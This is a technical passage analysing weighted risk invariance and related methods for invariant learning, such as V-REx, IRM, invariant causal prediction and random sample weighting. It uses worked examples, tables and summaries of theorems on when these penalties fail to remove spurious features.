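For example, suppose that in training the two invariant features are always within 0.1 of $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$. The rules "the first feature is positive" and "the sum of the features is positive" give the same answer for every training input, so no algorithm can determine from the training data which one generated the labels. The rules disagree at $(1, -2)$, and in an environment made up of such inputs, a learner that picked the wrong rule has an error rate of $1 - q$.

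Both rules in this example are spurious-free. The theorem therefore limits how well a learner can find the invariant predictor, not whether it can remove spurious features. The zeros and sevens illustrate this difference in reverse. If new environments contain only those two digits, the support condition holds, yet the WRI penalty is zero.

The support condition is also not sufficient. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can still fail when the invariant features stay within their training range but the spurious features take new values. In their analysis, linear regression needs no support condition, because training data can determine the coefficients, which also apply outside the training range.

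### Constant predictors

A constant predictor is spurious-free, so it has equal weighted risks for any valid weights. In the original version of the zeros and sevens, always answering 0 has these error rates:

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.19, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.61.$$

Under density weights, each digit has a total weight of 0.16 in each environment, so the weighted risk is $0.16 \times 0.05 + 0.16 \times 0.75 = 0.128$ in both environments. The WRI penalty is zero, as it is for the digit predictor.

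Only the ordinary training risk separates the constant, which has a total error of 0.80 over the two environments, from the digit predictor, which has 0.30. This risk term excludes constants from the exact minimum of the WRI objective for any $\lambda$, because the invariant predictor also has no penalty and has lower risk unless the expected label is the same for every value of the invariant features in the training data. However, training may not reach this minimum. A strong WRI penalty early in training could push a network towards a constant, as the V-REx penalty did on Colored MNIST.

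Unweighted risk can expose a constant when the label's distribution changes between environments. Always answering 0 has a gap of 42 points here, so V-REx would penalise it heavily. However, this depends on the constant. Under squared loss, a constant prediction $c$ has a risk of

$$\pi(1 - 2c) + c^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of examples with label 1. If $c = 0.5$, the risk is 0.25 for any $\pi$, so no change in the label's distribution can expose it.

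Once the V-REx coefficient exceeds about 150, this constant has a lower V-REx objective than the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor's squared-loss risks differ by 0.084, and the penalty on this gap then outweighs the constant's higher risk. The best constant for the training data, $c = 0.4$, has the same gap as the invariant predictor. A penalty on unweighted risks can thus rule out some constants, but it may also rule out the invariant predictor. On the original Colored MNIST, the two classes are about equally common in every environment, so each constant has nearly equal risks across environments, with or without weights.

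### Errors that cancel

A predictor that relies entirely on a spurious feature can also have equal weighted risks across environments, if a rise in its errors on one class offsets a fall on the other. Suppose the two classes are equally common after weighting, and shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time for both classes. In environment 1, colour gives the wrong label for 10% of class 0 and 20% of class 1. In environment 2, the rates are 20% for class 0 and 10% for class 1.

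A predictor that follows colour is wrong 15% of the time in both environments, although the relation between colour and label has changed:

| Images | Error of the colour predictor, environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the colour of label 0 | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| In the colour of label 1 | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| All | 15% | 15% |

The shape predictor also has equal risks, but its error rate is 25%, so the colour predictor has the lower penalised risk for every $\lambda$. Following colour is the most accurate rule in each environment even for a classifier that also has access to shape, so ERM selects it and adding the penalty does not change the selection. If a new environment had the wrong colour on 90% of images, the selected predictor would be wrong 90% of the time.

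General position excludes this case for linear predictors $aS + bC$. The average product of colour and label is 0.7 in both environments, so every such predictor has the same squared-loss risk in both. In a third environment with 10% mismatches in both classes, the colour predictor's error would be 10%, so its risk would no longer be equal across environments.

An exact cancellation is a coincidence, but an approximate one can be almost as harmful. If the mismatch rate for class 0 in environment 2 were 19% instead of 20%, the colour predictor's error there would be 14.5%. With every weight set to 1, the squared gap would be 0.000025, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 8,200 for the shape predictor to have the lower objective.

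One could instead require equality for many different weights. Let $\Phi$ be the features that a predictor uses, and let $r_e(\phi)$ be its expected loss in environment $e$ among examples with $\Phi = \phi$. For weights that depend on $\Phi$ and satisfy $\alpha p_i = \beta p_j$, the difference between the weighted risks is

$$\int \alpha(\phi)\,p_i(\phi)\,\bigl[r_i(\phi) - r_j(\phi)\bigr]\,d\phi.$$

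For a single choice of weights, equal weighted risk requires only that this integral be zero, so positive and negative differences between $r_i$ and $r_j$ can cancel. But if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are valid weights, so are $g\alpha$ and $g\beta$ for any function $g$ that is never negative. If $g$ is 1 where $r_i$ is larger than $r_j$ and 0 elsewhere, the integral can be zero only if $r_i$ is larger on a set with no weight. The same argument with $i$ and $j$ exchanged covers the case where $r_j$ is larger. So if the weighted risks are equal for every weighting function, $r_i(\phi) = r_j(\phi)$ almost everywhere that the environments overlap.

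The colour predictor fails this stricter test because, among images with the colour associated with label 0, its error is 18.2% in one environment and 11.1% in the other. The shape predictor passes, with an error of 25% for each shape in both environments.

The weights must be able to depend on every feature the predictor uses. Consider a predictor that outputs 0 or 0.5 for shapes of class 0, depending on colour, and 0.5 or 1 for shapes of class 1. Its squared-loss risk is 0.119 for each shape in both environments, compared with 0.1875 for the invariant predictor. It therefore passes for every weighting function of shape alone, even though it uses colour, but it would fail if the weights could also depend on colour. Its risk rises to 0.40 when colours are wrong 90% of the time.

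Wong and colleagues acknowledge that equal risks and equal label distributions are different conditions. They argue that, if the environments overlap enough, comparing the label's whole distribution given a learned representation, after density-ratio weighting, would reject any representation for which this distribution differs between environments. WRI compares only average losses because this is easier in practice. They note that the two conditions coincide in some cases, citing theorems by Krueger and colleagues, but the cancelling errors show that they don't coincide in general.

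### Models that fit the training data perfectly

If a model has zero loss on every training example, its weighted training risk is zero in every environment for any weights, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also small when the loss is small. Suppose the average training loss in each environment is at most $\delta$ and no weight exceeds $W$. Then any two weighted risks differ by at most $W\delta$, and the squared difference is at most $W^2\delta^2$. With $W = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, each pair of environments adds at most 0.0001 to the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$.

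Zero loss does not always mean that a model has memorised its data. Ahuja and colleagues describe a problem in which an invariant feature, equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, is identical to the label. A spurious feature, also 0 or 1, agrees with the label more than half the time, at a rate that differs between training environments. A classifier that answers 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} \geq \tfrac12\,(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}})$$

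makes no errors in any training environment as long as $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$. With $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0.5$, for example, it uses the spurious feature but never makes a mistake in training. If that feature took the value $-1$ in a new environment, the classifier would answer 0 for an input whose label is 1. More environments of the same kind would not help, even infinitely many, because the error is zero in all of them.

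In this small example, gradient descent eventually removes the spurious feature, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues propose an additional penalty based on the information bottleneck, which favours predictions that retain as little information about the input as possible. In practice, they penalise the variance of the model's output. They prove that when the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, training with the penalty reduces the ratio $|w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}|$ to 0.001 by a time when the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

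They also tested the idea on a synthetic problem in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label. With three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%, and adding the variance penalty to either reduced the error to zero. With six environments, ERM plus the penalty had an error of 2%, but IRM plus the penalty had 43%. The information bottleneck alone does not solve problems like the original Colored MNIST, where colour adds information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM with the bottleneck fails in a linear regression model with this property.

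High-dimensional models can reach zero training loss even when the invariant features do not determine the label, and gradient descent may then never discard the spurious features. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some problems, no rule for choosing among perfectly fitting linear classifiers can prevent reliance on spurious features.

Their model has two training environments and labels of $+1$ and $-1$, which are equally common. An input in environment $e$ is

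$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The vector $\mu_c$ is the direction of the invariant signal and $\mu_s$, at right angles to it, is the direction of the spurious signal. Only $\theta_e$, a number from $-1$ to 1, differs between environments. The *robust error* of a classifier is its highest error rate over all values of $\theta$ in this range.

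The invariant signal has the same distribution in both environments, so the weights in weighted risk invariance can be constant. Wald and colleagues show that equal risks would force a linear classifier to ignore $\mu_s$ if data were unlimited, so the problem comes entirely from fitting a finite sample.

A classifier $w$ fits the sample with *normalised margin* $\gamma$ if every training example satisfies

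$$\frac{y\,(w \cdot x)}{\lVert w \rVert} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}.$$

The theorem takes any sample sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, with total $N$, and any positive $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$. It sets $\theta_1 = 1$ and requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For any target error, there are then signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d > N$ for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

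- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below the target.
- The average of $yx$ over the training examples is a classifier that fits every example with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that fits every example with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The last statement holds whenever a learning method, including V-REx or WRI, produces such a fit. It would hold even for a method that knew which environment each example came from and used this information optimally.

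The first step of the proof is to show that the learned classifier can be treated as a weighted sum of training examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. The training data contain almost no information about the parts of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ outside the examples' span, so any other component of $w$ has a negligible effect. In high dimensions the examples are also nearly orthogonal, so each one's margin comes mostly from its own coefficient. Fitting all the examples in environment 1 therefore makes the sum of their coefficients positive, but each of those examples also adds a multiple of $\mu_s$ to $w$.

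Suppose $\theta_2 = 0$, so only examples from environment 1 contain the spurious signal. To ignore it, the classifier would need their coefficients to sum to about zero, which is incompatible with fitting them all. In a simulation with 800 examples from environment 1 and 100 from environment 2, Wald and colleagues made $\mu_s$ twice as long as $\mu_c$. If all the coefficients are equal and we ignore sampling noise, the ratio of the spurious signal in the classifier's output to the invariant signal is

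$$\frac{w \cdot \mu_s}{w \cdot \mu_c} \approx \frac{2^2 \times 800}{1^2 \times 900} \approx 3.6.$$

Any ratio of at least 1 gives an error rate of 50% or more at $\theta = -1$.

A classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still be invariant. In the theorem's setting, the classifier $w = \mu_c$ ignores the spurious signal and, if the target error is small enough, also fits the whole sample with high probability. But no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from other perfect fits using the training data.

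The theorem proves that difficult problems exist for the given sample sizes, not that every overparameterised model must fail. The construction makes the spurious signal stronger than the invariant one, sometimes only by a constant factor. With 800 and 100 examples and the largest allowed $\gamma$, the theorem requires $\theta_2$ to be above about $-0.04$, so it does not cover a second environment in which the spurious correlation clearly reverses. Wald and colleagues expect similar results for nonlinear classifiers but do not prove them.

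The simulation set $\theta_2 = 0$ and compared ERM with five other methods, including V-REx and IRMv1, the practical version of IRM with a gradient penalty, using 15 random seeds for each dimension. In low dimensions, the methods designed for invariance were much more robust than ERM. As the dimension grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy, and their robust accuracy approached that of ERM.

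Wald and colleagues also prove that, on data a linear classifier can separate, the direction of IRMv1's solution can converge only to that of a maximum-margin classifier as the penalty on weight size vanishes. They believe the proof would extend to V-REx, which came close to the same solution in their simulations.

### Applying the penalty to a smaller model

The two-stage algorithm in the theorem avoids the problem by applying the invariance requirement to only two parameters, $v_1$ and $v_2$. It splits each environment's data in half and uses the first halves to compute one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then combines them as $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$, choosing $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the held-out halves. The proof uses the constraint that examples with label 1 have the same average score in both environments.

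With unlimited data, this constraint requires $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$. If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, for example, the algorithm can choose $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$:

$$-0.5\,(\mu_c + \mu_s) + (\mu_c + 0.5\,\mu_s) = 0.5\,\mu_c.$$

The spurious signal cancels and half of the invariant signal remains. Wald and colleagues prove that the method also works with finite samples if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1 and both the samples and the signals are large enough. In their simulation, they instead used the V-REx penalty in the second stage. The resulting classifier stayed robust as the dimension grew and did not fit the training data perfectly. This supports using the same approach for equal risk, though the proof covers neither V-REx nor weighted risks.

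They also tested the approach on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The training set has 4,795 images. A fixed neural network turned each image into 512 features, which the researchers converted into 50 to 2,500 random features before fitting a linear classifier. They penalized the difference between backgrounds in the *false negative rate*, the share of waterbirds that the model classifies as landbirds.

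With ordinary one-stage training, the penalty reduced this difference only when the model had fewer than about 1,000 features. Above that number, the model fit the training data perfectly and the penalty had no effect. With two-stage training, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the full training set, so the benefit did not depend on held-out data. However, the criterion compares one type of error between backgrounds, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about penalties on weighted risk.

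WRI has no comparable safeguard in its standard algorithm, which computes the penalty on the same batches of data as the training loss.

| Solution | Why weighted risks are equal | Remedy | Status of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | Both risks are multiplied by zero | Density-ratio weights, or general position | Certain for ratio weights; otherwise an assumption, which does not exclude very small weights |
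| Environments with no inputs in common | Every valid weight is zero on the data | Training environments whose invariant features overlap | Depends on the data; no choice of weights can replace it |
| Constant predictor | It uses no features | The ordinary training risk | Proved for the exact minimum of the objective, but not for the training process |
| Cancelling errors | Higher loss on some inputs offsets lower loss on others | More varied environments | Leaves exact cancellation possible only by coincidence, but near-cancellation needs a very large penalty |
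| Cancelling errors | As above | Equality for every weighting function of the features used | Proved to equalise the loss at each feature value; WRI does not require it |
| Perfect fit to noiseless data | The loss is zero everywhere | Information bottleneck | Proved for a linear model in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label |
| Perfect fit in high dimensions | The training loss is zero | Apply the penalty to a small second-stage model | Proved for one linear model and a different constraint; supported by simulations with V-REx |

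## Learning the weights when the invariant features are unknown

A learner needs to know which features are invariant to compute the weights, but if it knew that, it could simply train on those features. Wong and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their algorithm starts by guessing the invariant features, computes weights from that guess, and then updates the predictor and the weights in turn.

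### Weights from a learned representation

Write the predictor as $f(x) = g(\Phi(x))$, where the representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features and $g$ turns the features into a prediction. For each environment $e$, a density model $d_e$ estimates how often each value of $\Phi(x)$ occurs there. The weighted risk in environment $i$, compared with environment $j$, is

$$R^{i,j}(f; d_j) = \mathbb{E}_{p_i}\left[d_j(\Phi(x))\,\ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

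If $\Phi$ contains exactly the invariant features and the density models are accurate, the learned weights are the density weights of the earlier sections. If $\Phi$ also contains spurious features, the weights are wrong, and the method can work only if the penalty still favours the invariant predictor.

It does so for the zeros and sevens. The table gives weighted error rates when the density models are exact for each choice of $\Phi$:

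| Features in $\Phi$ | Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Digit | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Colour | Colour | 0.054 | 0.111 |
| Digit and colour | Digit | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| Digit and colour | Colour | 0.0109 | 0.0184 |
| Digit and colour | Digit for zeros, colour for sevens | 0.0091 | 0.0151 |

The colour predictor fails even with weights computed from colour. Letting the weights depend on colour as well as the digit doesn't make the digit predictor fail, but only because colour is wrong equally often for both labels. If environment 2 had the wrong colour on 20% of images with label 0 and 40% of those with label 1, the digit predictor's risks in the third row would be 0.0222 and 0.0186, so it would incur a penalty.

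Extra features also weaken the penalty, because each combination of digit and colour is rarer than the digit alone. The digit predictor now has a lower objective than the mixed rule only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1,940, instead of 270.

### The loss and the alternating updates

The full WRI loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j}\left(R^{i,j}(f; d_j) - R^{j,i}(f; d_i)\right)^2 + \kappa \sum_e \mathbb{E}_{p_e}\left[-\log d_e(\Phi(x))\right].$$

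The first is the ordinary training risk, the second penalises differences between weighted risks, and the third penalises low density estimates.

Training alternates between the predictor and the density models:

1. Draw a batch of examples from every environment, compute the loss, and update the predictor while holding the density models fixed.
2. After every $\omega$ predictor updates, hold the predictor fixed and update the density models $n_d$ times, with a new batch each time.

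The default settings for the DomainBed image benchmarks are $\omega = 1$ and $n_d = 4$, so the density models get four updates for each update of the predictor.

Wong and colleagues found that the size of the penalty varied greatly in practice, even when they knew the true density of the invariant features, which made $\lambda$ hard to choose. In response, they passed each density model's output through a sigmoid function that keeps it within a fixed range, by default 0.05 to 1. They also divided the penalty by the average negative log-likelihood, $-\log d_e$.

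The bounds rule out weights of exactly zero, but they also limit how well the model can represent a real density. With the default range, the most common input can get at most 20 times the weight of the rarest. The benchmark runs used 32 or 64 features. For a standard normal distribution in 64 dimensions, an increase of one standard deviation in the log density multiplies the density by about 290. The learned weights may therefore be much flatter than the true densities. Dividing by the negative log-likelihood does not protect against small weights, because the negative log-likelihood grows as the density estimates shrink.

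In these runs, Wong and colleagues also set $\Phi$ to the identity function, because this gave the most consistent results. The density models then received all the pretrained features, including any spurious ones, so Proposition 1 does not apply to the resulting weights.

### What the log-density term prevents

Without the third term, the density models could minimise the penalty by giving every example a weight of zero. The representation could also make every weight zero by separating the environments so that their features never overlap. The third term discourages both, because $-\log d_e$ goes to infinity as the estimated density goes to zero.

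It also discourages a less obvious way to shrink the weights. Suppose $\Phi$ has one continuous feature with an exact density. Multiplying the feature by 10 divides its density by 10 and the penalty by 100, and $g$ can undo the scaling to keep the predictions the same. The third term then rises by $\kappa \log 10$, or about $2.3\kappa$, for each environment. Scaling the feature towards zero would instead lower the term without limit, so the density output needs an upper bound too.

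The term with coefficient $\kappa$ pulls the density model towards the maximum-likelihood estimate if the model belongs to the right family of normalised distributions. But a flexible network with a bounded output has no fixed total mass, so a large $\kappa$ pushes its output towards the upper bound everywhere. The weights are then constant and the penalty becomes that of V-REx. If $\kappa$ is too small, the weights shrink and training approaches ERM.

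The density models also train on the second term, so training can reduce a gap between weighted risks by distorting the weights, even when the gap comes from a spurious feature. For example, the mixed rule in the last row of the table has risks of 0.0091 and 0.0151. If the density model for environment 1 put the share of sevens at about 10% instead of 20%, both risks would be 0.0091 and the penalty would be zero. This distortion raises the log-density term by only about $0.042\kappa$, while the mixed rule's total training error is 0.07 lower than the digit predictor's. So when the risk is the error rate and $\kappa$ is below about 1.65, the mixed rule can reach a lower total loss than the digit predictor with accurate densities, however large $\lambda$ is.

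### What the theory covers

Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 assume correct weights, computed from the true invariant features. Wong and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the alternating procedure. The usual argument that alternating minimisation never increases the loss does not apply directly, because the predictor and the density models use different values of $\lambda$ (1 and 5 by default) and each step uses a random batch. The two steps therefore do not reduce a single fixed function.

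The phrase "necessary and sufficient", from the appendix that introduces this problem, is therefore too strong. Sufficiency has been proved only for linear regression, and the earlier counterexample shows that it can fail even there with density weights. Necessity can also fail when the weights come from a learned representation, as it did for the digit predictor when colour was less reliable for one label than for the other.

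The evidence for learned weights is therefore experimental.

### A test with two Gaussian features

The simplest experiment uses the linear regression model of Theorem 1 with one invariant and one spurious feature. Wong and colleagues trained a two-layer linear model. The first layer multiplies each feature by its own coefficient, and the second turns the results into a prediction.

The invariant feature has a normal distribution, so the density of the first layer's output has an exact formula and does not have to be estimated in the test. The weights start from the joint density of both features, not the density of the invariant feature alone, and change as the first layer changes.

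The researchers started training from two points, one with equal coefficients on the two features and one with all the weight on the spurious feature. Under WRI, the spurious coefficient went to zero from both. Under ERM, it settled at a non-zero value. (A sentence in the appendix gives the opposite result for ERM, but it contradicts the figure's caption and is probably a slip.)

The second starting point is more informative because its initial weights depend only on the spurious feature. Training still corrected both the predictor and the weights, so it can recover from a bad initial guess.

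But the test is easy in other ways. The invariant and spurious features are already separate inputs, so the model can remove the spurious one by setting a single coefficient to zero. In an image, the model would first have to separate shape from colour. Using the exact density also removes the risk, described above, that a density model will distort the weights and so hide a gap. Wong and colleagues call the results promising but expect them to be less clear for data from an unknown distribution.

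### How accurate the learned densities are

Wong and colleagues also tested a neural network on the same Gaussian problem in place of the exact formula. The network had a bounded output and made no assumption about the type of distribution. Since such a network learns a density only up to a constant factor, they rescaled its estimates to fit the true density as closely as possible before measuring the error. The error relative to that of a constant estimate fell during training.

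After 3,000 passes through the data, the learned density for each environment closely matched the shape of the true density of the invariant feature where the two environments overlapped. Outside this region, the estimates were extrapolations and could be far from the true density.

The loss explains this pattern. In the penalty, $d_2$ multiplies only the losses of examples from environment 1, so errors in $d_2$ where environment 1 has no data hardly affect the penalty, and optimizing the penalty does not correct them. These errors matter more if someone uses the density to detect unfamiliar inputs.

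The rescaling could also hide an error that does matter. Weighted risk invariance still holds if both density models are wrong by the same factor, but not if they are wrong by different factors. If $d_1$ were correct and $d_2$ were twice the true density, a spurious-free predictor's weighted risk would be twice as high in environment 1 as in environment 2. A test that fits a separate constant for each environment would not detect this.

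### Densities or density ratios

Density ratios have stronger theoretical support, since the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds for them given enough environments. They also require fewer equalities. If one of the $k$ environments serves as the reference, density ratios need $k - 1$ ratios and $k - 1$ equalities. Density weights need $k$ density models and an equality for every pair of environments, or $k(k-1)/2$ equalities. For three environments that is three equalities instead of two, but for 20 it is 190 instead of 19. Wong and colleagues consider the saving unimportant when there are few environments.

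In return, density weights stay defined for inputs that occur in only one environment, and they tend to vary less. To show why variation matters, Wong and colleagues adapt an argument from *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and let $\hat{R}$ be the weighted risk estimated from $n$ examples. By Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, the true weighted risk $R$ satisfies

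$$R \leq \hat{R} + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $M$ is the largest weight, or 1 if all the weights are smaller, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted loss.

For the zeros and sevens, take the digit predictor, 1,000 images from environment 2 and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Weights in environment 2 | Largest weight | Variance of weighted loss | Weighted risk | Margin of error |
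|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio (4 for zeros, 0.25 for sevens) | 4 | 0.164 | 0.09 | 0.039 |
| Density (0.8 for zeros, 0.2 for sevens) | 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.011 |

The margin is almost four times smaller with density weights, partly because these weights have a smaller scale, which also shrinks the risk. Relative to the risk, the margin falls from about 44% to 22%. The advantage can be much larger for continuous features, where a ratio may have no upper limit, which would make the bound uninformative.

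Wong and colleagues warn that this result does not bound WRI's sample complexity, which is the amount of data the method needs. The result assumes that the weights are known and that the predictor was chosen before seeing the data, but WRI learns both from the data.

### Two other uses of sample weights

Other methods use weights for different purposes. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, use them to emphasise difficult examples. In 2023, He, Shen and colleagues, in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, used them to simulate several environments from one dataset. The methods compare as follows:

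| Method | What determines an example's weight | What the penalty pushes towards | Identification result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRI | Estimated density of its features in another environment | Equal weighted risks for every pair of environments | For linear regression with correct density-ratio weights and enough environments |
| Tail reweighting | A network trained to emphasise difficult examples | A zero gradient of the weighted risk in each environment | None |
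| Random sample weighting | A randomly drawn function of the input | A zero gradient of the risk under each random weighting | None; a theorem compares the variances of coefficients |

Tail reweighting trains two networks against each other. The predictor minimises the objective, while the second network chooses weights to maximise it. These weights sum to one within each environment, so the second network cannot shift attention from one environment to another. If $R_e(w)$ is the weighted risk in environment $e$ after multiplying every prediction by $w$, the objective is the average over environments of

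$$R_e(1) + \lambda\,\lvert R_e'(1)\rvert - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}_e.$$

The middle term is zero when a slight rescaling of the predictions would not lower the risk. It is the same kind of gradient penalty as in IRMv1 and does not compare risks between environments. $\mathrm{KL}_e$ measures how far the weights are from uniform, and $\tau$ controls how strongly they can concentrate on a few examples. If the middle term is absent and the weights can take any values, the best weight for an example with loss $\ell$ is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. An example with a loss of 2 gets 6.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1 when $\tau = 1$, but only 1.2 times when $\tau = 10$.

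The weighting network takes the whole input, so its weights may depend on spurious features. Suppose that, in environment 1 of the zeros-and-sevens example, it doubled the weight of every image with the colour associated with label 1. Label 1 would then make up 8.3% of the total weight on zeros instead of 5%, and 84% of the total weight on sevens instead of 75%. The invariant predictor's outputs would be too low for both digits, so it would incur a gradient penalty even though it ignores colour.

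Wang and colleagues prove that if the parameter sets are closed and bounded, the weighted risks and gradients stay bounded and their minimax problem has a solution. They also prove that the parameters converge if the length of the $k$th update is at most $k^{-p}$ for some $p > 1$. This bound makes the total distance travelled finite, so the parameters converge whatever direction the updates take. The result therefore does not show that training reaches a solution to the minimax problem, or that any solution it reaches is invariant.

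The main experiment reversed a spurious correlation at test time and added noise to the features. In the hardest setting, accuracy on the worst group was 68.4% when the weights applied to both the risk and the gradient penalty, and 60.5% when they applied only to the risk. This supports using the same weights in both places. The evidence that weighting itself helps is weaker, because in a separate set of runs on the same setting, accuracy was still 68.9% when a large $\tau$ made the weights almost uniform.

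Random sample weighting needs only one source of data. At each training step, it draws several random weight functions $w(x)$, treats each reweighted dataset as an environment, and applies an invariance penalty across them. He and colleagues assume ordinary covariate shift. They call a set of variables $S$ invariant if the remaining variables $V$ give no further information about the label once $S$ is known. A model with the right form would have no reason to use $V$. The trouble comes from a linear model fitted to

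$$Y = \beta_S S + g(S) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is non-linear. The linear model cannot represent $g(S)$, so it may use $V$ as a substitute, and this substitute can fail when the distribution of the inputs changes.

Their theorem says that, across the random weightings, the fitted coefficient of $S$ varies less than that of $V$. It assumes that the weightings leave the second moments of the inputs unchanged, and that $\mathbb{E}[S\,g(S)]$ varies less than $\mathbb{E}[V\,g(S)]$. For one variable of each kind, both with unit variance and with correlation $r$, the least-squares formula gives

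$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\beta_V) - \mathrm{Var}(\tilde\beta_S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[V g(S)]) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S g(S)])}{1 - r^2}.$$

The conclusion is therefore equivalent to the second assumption. Even when the conclusion holds, it establishes only which coefficient is more stable, not that training with the penalty removes $V$.

In one simulation of this problem, the mean squared error in the worst test environment was 1.15 for ERM, about 0.6 for both versions of random weighting, and 0.64 for the best competing method, which infers environments from pooled data. In a simulation with 30 variables, random weighting and that competing method had almost the same average error.

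Random weights cannot replace real environments when the spurious feature is an effect of the label. In the original Colored MNIST, a weight that depends on shape and colour can change how often each combination occurs, but not the label's distribution within a combination. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the source data, no such weighting can produce the reversed relation between colour and label found in the test environment.

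## Stronger conditions applied to the same problem

Equal risk requires only that the average loss be the same in every environment, which can happen even when the label relates to the prediction differently in each. Other methods compare the whole distribution of errors, the best way to use a set of features, or the average label for each value of the prediction. None of them uses weights, and they exclude many of the accidental solutions that equal risk allows. But they allow other accidental solutions, and most of their conditions are harder to check from data.

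### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, asked which input variables could be the direct causes of the label. In their linear method, a set of variables $S$ passes if there is one coefficient vector $\gamma$, zero outside $S$, such that in every environment $e$

$$Y = \gamma \cdot X + \varepsilon_e, \qquad \varepsilon_e \text{ independent of } X_S, \qquad \varepsilon_e \sim F.$$

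The error distribution $F$ is unknown but must be the same in every environment, whereas equal risk would require only the mean squared error to match. A non-linear version of the condition requires $p_e(Y \mid X_S)$ to be the same across environments.

The method tests every set of variables and returns the variables that all the accepted sets share. A test at the 5% level accepts the true set of direct causes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the shared variables are all direct causes. This guarantee holds with any number of environments, but with too few, many sets are accepted and the method returns fewer variables, possibly none.

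The linear example with one spurious feature shows this. In it, $Y = X_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon$ and $X_{\text{spu}} = \mu Y + \eta$, where $X_{\text{inv}}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ each have variance 1, and $\mu$ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The set containing only $X_{\text{inv}}$ passes. The empty set also passes, because the label has variance 2 in both environments, so the accepted sets have no variable in common. If the variance of $X_{\text{inv}}$ were 4 in the second environment, the label's variance there would be 5. The empty set would then fail, and the method would return $X_{\text{inv}}$. Invariant covariate shift therefore helps this method identify the cause, although it creates problems for equal risk.

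The practical test is weaker than the condition. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals across environments. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives a case that this test misses. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = X_1 + U$. The variances of $X_1$ and $U$ are 1 and 4 in the first environment, and 4 and 1 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so $\{X_2\}$ is not invariant. But the pooled regression gives a coefficient of 0.5, and the residual $0.5X_1 - 0.5U + \varepsilon$ has the same distribution in both environments. The test accepts both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$, and the method returns nothing. The predictor $0.5X_2$ also has equal risk in both environments, so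 in this case the test is no stronger than equal risk.

### IRM and calibration

IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

This is a non-convex problem with one optimisation nested inside another. IRMv1 replaces it with a penalty on the derivative of each risk when a factor $w$ rescales the predictions:

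$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda \sum_e \left(\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

For squared loss, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)]$. It is zero if no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk.

Wald and colleagues proposed calibration in every environment in 2021. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X) = t] = t \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and every value } t \text{ that } f \text{ takes}.$$

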